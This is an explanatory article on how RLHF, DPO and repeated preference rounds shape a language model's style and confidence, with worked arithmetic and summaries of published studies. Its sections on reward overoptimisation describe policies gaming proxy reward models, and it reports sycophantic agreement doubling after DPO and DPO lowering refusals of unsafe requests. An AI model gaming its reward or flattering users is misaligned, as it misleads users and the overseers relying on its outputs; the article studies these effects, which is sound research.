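# How DPO, RLHF and repeated preference rounds differ, and what they do to a model's style and confidence

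## Training a language model on comparisons between answers

Preference training is a stage in developing a language model. The developer takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled, and adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more probable. The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. RLHF first trains a separate scoring model on the pairs, then optimises the language model against its scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. Developers can run either method once or repeat it over several rounds with fresh answers.

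Critics blame this training for long answers, bullet points, sameness and unearned confidence. They agree less on whether the cause is the preference labels, the training method or the repeated rounds.

### What a model does before it sees any comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as

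$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer and y_t its t-th token. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after a question about Australia's capital, and then gives a full stop 0.8, the answer "Canberra." has probability 0.72. The model in this role, as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, is the *policy*.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of text, which produces a model that is good at continuing documents but is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to give each token in them a higher probability.

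SFT needs somebody to produce an answer worth copying, and that is the expensive part. Few people can write a good limerick on demand, but most can tell which of two is funnier. The same holds for many explanations, summaries and letters, so a comparison costs less than a demonstration. (It holds less well for facts that the judge cannot check, which will matter for confidence.)

A second reason to train on comparisons, even when good answers are plentiful, is that a bad answer next to a good one may teach the model something that the good one alone does not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. When the researchers did further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, their model got worse. It improved when they instead paired Qwen3 32B's output with output from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about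 fifty times smaller, and trained on the contrast. Their explanation, which they call "delta learning", is that the gap between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Suppose somebody asks when the village church was built, and the model has only weak evidence for 1742. Two answers might give that date and differ only in wording, such as "The builders finished it in 1742" and "Probably 1742, but I'm not certain."

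Suppose also that the policy produces the assertive wording 40% of the time and the hedged wording 60%, and that raters who see one of each pick the assertive answer in 60% of comparisons. The labels don't record whether 1742 is right.

To turn such percentages into something a training procedure can use, most methods assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which *CE-RM* (2026) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each answer has a number attached, its reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

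$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which converts the reward gap between two answers into the probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the church example, a 60% preference for the assertive answer corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in its favour. Only the gap affects the predictions, so rewards of 0.405 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 10.405 and 10.

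In the example, the 40% describes the policy and the 60% describes the raters. The raters' preference is mild, since they still chose the hedge four times in ten. The labels alone don't determine whether the trained model will assert half the time, 60% of the time, or nearly always.

The Bradley–Terry model also discards information about how raters differ. A 60% result could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the assertive answer, or that six raters in ten always prefer it and the other four never do. Fitting the model to the pooled labels gives the same gap of 0.405 in both cases.

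### Keeping the model close to where it started

If training only maximised reward, the policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Preference training therefore usually penalises the policy for departing from a *reference model*, a frozen copy typically taken when preference training began.

The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

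The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. In the church example, the reference model asserts 40% of the time. A policy that asserts 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.020. At 90%, the divergence is 0.551, which is 27 times as large for a shift five times as large. The penalty therefore discourages large changes of style much more than small ones.

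A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that a large β keeps the policy near the reference model and a small β lets it move further away. Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on open models from a group of Swiss institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used β = 25 in one DPO stage and β = 0.1 in another. The first stage divided each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens. For a 250-token answer, that makes β = 25 equivalent to 25/250 = 0.1 without the division, so the two settings may be about equally strict.

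### Offline and online data, rounds and epochs

Training is *offline* when the answers and labels are fixed before it starts, and *online* when the current policy writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. The Apertus team ran DPO both ways. For the offline version, they collected answers from 24 other models and built the pairs in advance. For the online version of their 8-billion-parameter model, they sampled 12 answers per prompt from the current policy, had a judge model score them, paired the best with the worst, and updated the model before moving to the next batch.

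A side experiment compared offline and online DPO, starting both from the same SFT model, on IFEval, a benchmark of whether answers obey checkable instructions. The SFT model scored 80.2, offline DPO scored 80.0, and online DPO with eight answers per prompt scored 86.1. The effect of DPO evidently depends on the recipe. These two recipes also used different judges, so the fresher answers in online DPO may not account for the whole difference.

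Zhao and colleagues use *on-policy* and *off-policy* to describe whether a model trains on its own answers, and *online* and *offline* to describe whether the data set is fixed. The two distinctions usually coincide, but not always. If a developer samples answers from the SFT model, labels them once and trains on them for a week, the data set is offline throughout, but the answers are on-policy only at the start, because the model changes as it trains.

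An *epoch* is one pass over a data set. A *round* is a full cycle of sampling answers from the latest policy, labeling them, and training on the labels. Three epochs on 10,000 pairs use the same pairs three times, while three rounds of 10,000 use 30,000 different pairs, and the later pairs contain answers that the original model might rarely have given. In the church example, if a first round lifts the assertive share from 40% to 50%, the second round draws its answers from a 50/50 policy, whereas a second epoch would keep using answers from the 40/60 policy.

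Developers now tend to avoid extra epochs. The Olmo and Apertus teams both trained on their preference data for a single epoch, and Ettinger and colleagues report that stopping early was important for good results. But developers still use repeated rounds. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a chat specialist that went through several RLHF iterations. After each one, the developers tested the model on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and gathered data aimed at them. Because developers often change the data on purpose between rounds, it is hard to say what repetition by itself did. Online training is the limiting case, in which each round is a single batch. The online run for the small Apertus model went through 948 batches in one epoch.

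### Who supplies the labels

In RLHF, people sometimes choose between two answers to provide the preference data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a smaller NVIDIA model, lists three sources of this data: HelpSteer3, a published set of annotations; votes from LMArena, a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots; and newer human judgements that the company collected. The company used all three to train a reward model, which then did the judging during RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) explains how such a judge works. It receives the conversation and two candidate answers, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

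Other developers skip the human data at this stage. According to Lambert, most modern DPO uses preferences from a strong model. Xu and colleagues built their offline pairs by having a Qwen model rate every answer from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, then averaging the four scores. For the online stage they used only the helpfulness score, partly because the four were highly correlated. Answers that are good in one way may tend to be good in the others or, more worryingly, the judge may have been unable to separate truth from general appeal.

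Nobody judges the Olmo delta-learning pairs, because the larger model's answer is the chosen one by rule. Training therefore favors any habit of style that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks, whether or not anyone likes it.

This choice affects the model's behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage. Training on the rule-made pairs alone gave a higher rate than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Both runs used DPO, so the difference came from the pairs.

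### Where preference training sits in current pipelines

Many models now also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance by running tests on code. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. Open recipes, including Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, have usually put preference training between SFT and RLVR, but several reports from 2026 do not follow that order.

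| Model | Stages after pretraining | Form of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Offline DPO |
| Nemotron 3 Super | SFT, RLVR, software-engineering RL, RLHF | RLHF as a last stage, with the same reward model also in use during RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, RLVR, distillation from specialist models | Several RLHF iterations on the chat specialist |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RLVR, DPO, alignment with a published charter | Online DPO |
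| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, RLVR, DPO | Offline DPO, then online DPO |

The order of the training stages matters when tracing a habit to its source, because later stages partly overwrite earlier ones. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model scored 42.2 after SFT on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a correction for length. DPO raised the score to 69.7, but RLVR then lowered it to 59.8, erasing over a third of the gain. On the MATH benchmark, DPO raised the score from 74.4 to 86.6, and RLVR raised it further to 93.4. Comparing only the pretrained and released models would show the combined effect of all the stages, but not which stage caused which change.

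Some developers publish the model after every stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists such checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, which together cover both orders. Commercial developers publish much less. Lambert suspects that DPO plays a small part at frontier laboratories, which have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He concludes that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

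That is an opinion about quality, and it doesn't cover how the methods change the way a model writes. It leaves open whether RLHF and DPO produce the same model from the same pairs, and what further rounds do to style. It also leaves open whether models become more confident, which could mean that they assign higher probabilities to their own words, give higher numbers when asked how sure they are, or hedge less. The church example raises all three questions. The policy starts at 40% assertive and the raters lean 60 to 40. Arithmetic, and then experiments, can help show where the assertive share ends up and whether the labels, the method or the number of rounds moved it there.

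## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF needs human labels only in its first stage, to fit the reward model. In the second stage, the policy generates answers to prompts and trains on the reward model's scores, so no raters are needed. The developer can therefore train on far more answers than anyone could read, but the policy also learns from the reward model's errors.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

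The method was first used on tasks other than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards. A contractor took three to five seconds per comparison, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a backflip, which is hard to define with a hand-written formula.

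Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only on example summaries. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced this work with a different family of models, Pythia.

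*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF to general instructions, turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Both figures include the benefit of SFT. Raters also preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the preference stage added.

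### From labels to a reward model

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. Most of the answers came from SFT models and some from policies that had already been through PPO. The contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but did the reverse in the final evaluation. A reward model learns such priorities from the rankings, along with any preference the raters have for confident wording.

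The reward model is itself a language model. The developer removes the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and puts in one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points, and it rises to 3.05 when the chosen answer trails by 3.

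In the church example, 60 of every 100 labels favour the assertive answer. If the reward model gives that answer a lead of g, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln \sigma(g) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest where σ(g) = 0.6, at g = 0.405. With enough data the reward model therefore recovers the raters' mild preference exactly. It does not exaggerate it.

Real reward models are less exact. The InstructGPT team trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on other contractors' choices, which the models predicted correctly 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the error may be disagreement between people. Raters also make mistakes when one option is much better, which the plain Bradley–Terry model predicts will almost never happen, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the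 time.

The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy they trained, including the one with 175 billion parameters. Larger reward models were less stable in training and took far more compute to run.

### Maximising the reward with PPO

The second stage looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty:

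$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Stiennon and colleagues point out that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) warn in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without the penalty, a policy may even end up writing gibberish that scores well.

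PPO approaches the maximum by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the tokens in that answer more or less probable. The direction depends on whether the score was good for that prompt, since 0.8 may be excellent for a hard question and mediocre for an easy one. A second network, the *value network*, predicts the score the policy will get. If it predicts 0.3 and the answer gets 0.8, the answer has an *advantage* of 0.5. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

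One lucky answer could still cause a large change in the policy, so PPO clips the update. It divides each token's current probability by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the answer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move it outside a fixed range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 for InstructGPT. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.40 under the older policy, there is no incentive to raise it above 0.48 until the policy writes new answers.

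Clipping limits how quickly the policy changes but not the total change, because it compares the policy with a recent version of itself. Five successive 20% increases would raise a probability from 0.40 to 0.995. Only the KL penalty or stopping early keeps the policy near the reference model.

This setup takes a lot of computing power because it involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value network, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

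### The policy that RLHF aims for

PPO is a way of searching, but there is an exact formula for what it is searching for. Written out for a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} \right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one that does:

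$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \ln Z$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\* itself: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and normalise. (DPO starts by inverting this formula.)

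In the church example, the reference model is assertive 40% of the time, and the assertive answer has a reward of 0.405 against 0 for the hedge. At β = 1, the assertive answer's weight is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the hedge's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the trained policy is assertive half the time. At β = 0.1, the assertive answer's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 57.7. The weights become 23.1 and 0.6, so the trained policy is assertive about 97.5% of the time.

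| β | Assertive share of the best policy | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | 83.5% | 0.402 |
| 0.1 | 97.5% | 0.788 |

The raters are the same in every row, but at β = 0.1 the policy hedges in only about one in forty answers. A single round of training, with an error-free reward model, has turned a mild preference into near-uniform behavior. The labels determine the direction of the change, and β determines most of its size. The policy's share of unhedged answers matches the raters' 60% only at β = 0.5, and that is a coincidence of these particular numbers.

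This happens because the objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward. Moving from 40% to 97.5% assertive raises the expected reward by about 0.23. The penalty for that move is 0.08 at β = 0.1, which is less than the gain, but 0.79 at β = 1, which is more. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the hedge disappears. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this result as "preference collapse".

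The optimal policy π\* depends on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This is another reason published β values are hard to compare. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. At that value, the rewards in the church example would make the assertive answer more than 400 million times as probable as the hedge under π\*. A real policy should not be expected to favor the assertive answer that strongly, because π\* is the result of a perfect search and PPO runs stop well short of it. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining faults, so RLHF evidently does not produce assertive wording with every set of labels.

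A strong penalty also doesn't preserve everything the original model could do. InstructGPT's RLHF stage lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β a hundredfold, to 2, did not restore the scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates mostly restored them.

### When the score rises and quality falls

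The reward model is trained on raters' judgements of a limited set of answers, and the policy's answers become less like these as it trains. The reward model can then mispredict what raters would prefer. Past some point, its score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

Measuring this requires tracking true quality throughout training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human raters. They took the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. Since the gold model could score any answer at little expense, they could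 see where the proxy scores diverged from the gold scores.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For PPO, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init})}$$

where π_init is the policy before reinforcement learning and the researchers fitted a and b to the data. On this curve, the gold score is back at its starting level once the policy has gone e ≈ 2.7 times as far as the peak, or about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later. More labels helped as well, provided that they were new: training a proxy for four epochs instead of one did nothing for the gold score, but four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

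A riddle from the paper shows what the failure looks like. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the researchers used *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score had risen to 0.90 and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. (The gold model was no great judge of riddles either. At n = 30,000 it gave an answer about potholes 0.55, more than the sponge.)

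Gao and colleagues put most of the decline in the gold score down to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then produce answers so long that this is no longer true. They had seen policies do this in other experiments. They also show that random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold score would keep rising.

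The same could happen with assertive wording. If the SFT model mostly sounded sure when it had good evidence, the labelled pairs would contain few confident guesses. A reward model might then learn to score assertive wording highly, and reward the policy for sounding sure about everything.

In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model, whatever β was. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement. Two policies at the same distance from the reference model may therefore have undergone very different amounts of optimisation.

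The main limitation of the experiment is that the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment can't show errors in the labels themselves. If human raters cannot check the date of the church and prefer the assertive answer, a confident wrong date also gets a high gold score, and the curve shows no problem.

Later work has mostly described the problem more broadly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it also affects training with AI judges and with programs that check answers, because any single score leaves out most of what people care about and gives very different answers the same mark. They list an authoritative tone and formatting among the easily produced features that a policy can exaggerate. Their framework organises other researchers' findings and adds no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the curves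 above.

More surprisingly, the same curve appears without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts instead of the gold score. The formula from the PPO experiments fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4's verdicts can be biased, so these win rates are a rough guide to quality. Still, leaving out the reward model does not seem to get rid of overoptimisation.

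## Direct preference optimisation

RLHF trains a reward model on labels, then uses it to train a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which reverses the second step by deriving a reward from the policy. Every policy is the best one for some reward, so a developer can treat the policy itself as the reward model and fit it to the labels directly.

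### Deriving the loss

The best policy under RLHF multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and divides by a normalising term, Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

This is no use on its own, because Z is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same for both. It cancels:

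$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can calculate. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π\* and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

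$$L_{DPO} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. This is the reward model's loss with one substitution. Where the reward model had a score, DPO has the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The *margin* of a pair is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

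With this substitution, DPO can still represent any preferences that a separate reward model could. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this form, and the two differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

Each update needs only the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the frozen reference model. Training requires no sampling from the policy and no value network. The main practical complication is that the reference model should resemble whatever produced the answers. When no such model was available, the DPO paper first fine-tuned one on the chosen answers.

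### What an update does

Differentiating the loss shows the direction in which training moves the policy. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{DPO} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The sigmoid in front weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward ranks it. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when both implicit rewards are zero. It is 0.88 if the rejected answer's reward is higher by 2, and 0.05 if the chosen answer's is higher by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

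Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18. (Values like these are normal, since even a good sentence is one of a vast number of possible sentences.) After some training, the values are −21 and −25. The implicit rewards are then

$$0.1 \times (-21 + 20) = -0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times (-25 + 18) = -0.7$$

The margin is 0.6, and the loss has improved from 0.693 to 0.437. The rejected answer used to be about 7 times as probable as the chosen one, and now the chosen one is about 55 times as probable as the rejected one. But the chosen answer has also become less likely, at 37% of its original probability.

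Many other outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| State of the policy | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen answer more likely | −19 | −23 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Chosen answer slightly less likely | −21 | −25 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Chosen answer almost gone | −40 | −44 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

In the last row, the policy has almost stopped giving either answer. The loss constrains only the gap between the two answers, and the probability they lose has to go to answers that no rater compared.

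### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability during successful training. Several teams had already seen this and attributed it to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues studied it in a simpler setting, using three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each DPO run used a single prompt with two one-word answers, and followed a round of SFT on the preferred one.

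The chosen word still lost probability in every reported setting. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless, because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case and to versions with a space in front. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the words that gained included "Yes", the opposite answer.

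A language model represents each word as a vector and gives high scores to words whose vectors align with its internal state. DPO pushes that state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point in an unexpected direction. For example, if one coordinate measures disagreement and is 1 for "No", 1.2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", then "No" minus "Never" is −0.2, which points towards agreement. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but this example shows how training a model to prefer one negative word to another can push it towards "Yes".

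For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two answers in a pair are. To test the score, they trained on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The more similar the two answers were by this score, the more probability the chosen answers lost. With the least similar pairs, the chosen answers became more likely, as one would expect. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict the effect.

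In their most worrying experiment, they tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per request from each model and labelled refusals as better than non-refusals. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model was used to choose between them. DPO instead reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

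This result came from applying DPO to pairs whose two answers were too similar. The labels did not favour it, since none ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall and raised refusals. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards high probability for the chosen answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO still often improves general instruction following, and infer that displacement is often benign there. They also say it is hard to describe which answers become more likely for ordinary prompts. Displacement could plausibly cause trouble with the pairs in the church example, because "The builders finished it in 1742" and "Probably 1742, but I'm not certain" share most of their content. Training might favour the assertive wording over the hedged one while making an answer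 with a different date more likely than either, though nobody has tested this.

### Where the lost probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) partly explains where the probability taken from rejected responses goes. Much of it moves to whichever output was already most likely. The paper calls this the *squeezing effect*, which results from the softmax function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities.

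Suppose the next token has four options, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the 1% option. A gradient step lowers that option's raw score and raises each other option's score in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The most likely option gains about ten percentage points, nearly all of it from the two middle options, which the preference labels didn't cover. The rejected option loses less than one point.

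A real DPO update pushes the chosen answer up as well as the rejected answer down. Where both answers continue from exactly the same text, the two pushes cancel for every token except the next token in each answer. Once the answers diverge, the preceding text differs, so the pushes act on different predictions and need not cancel.

Ren and Sutherland checked this on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, along with rephrased versions of both that were not in the training data. All of these became less likely during DPO. They also tracked the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This was faster than the rise in the chosen answers' log-probability during SFT, from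 −130 to −90.

Put together, the favourite tokens may not form a good or even coherent answer, because the model predicts each one from the chosen answer up to that point. The measured distribution becomes more peaked, which can raise a model's token confidence without adding to its knowledge. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may also be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

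The effect is worst when the rejected answer was improbable to begin with, as is often the case in offline pairs, because other models or people wrote the answers. One remedy is to run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, which makes the rejected answers more probable before DPO lowers their probability. Before DPO, a model trained this way won 47% of comparisons with one trained only on the chosen answers. After four epochs of DPO on both, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%.

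Training on the policy's own answers should also reduce squeezing, because the policy is unlikely to sample answers to which it assigns very low probability. But it does not remove displacement. In the refusal experiment, the models generated the pairs themselves, and refusal rates still dropped sharply because the answers in each pair were too similar.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's upward push on preferred answers from its downward push on rejected ones, and found signs that the downward push may help DPO generalise better than SFT. Recent fixes therefore try to control the downward push rather than remove it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens it when the rejected answer is already extremely unlikely, since pushing further teaches the model little and disturbs the rest of the distribution. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in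 Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to updates along directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

### Why the margin has no natural limit

If the data contains all 100 labels from the church example, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.405, the same as for the reward model. A larger margin would increase the loss on the 40 minority labels by more than it reduced the loss on the other 60.

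In practice, most pairs in preference datasets get only one label, which looks the same as a unanimous verdict. The loss on the pair is then −ln σ(margin), which is down to 0.0025 at a margin of 6 and keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, without ever reaching it. If the one rater preferred the hedge, which would happen 40% of the time, the loss would push the policy without limit in the opposite direction.

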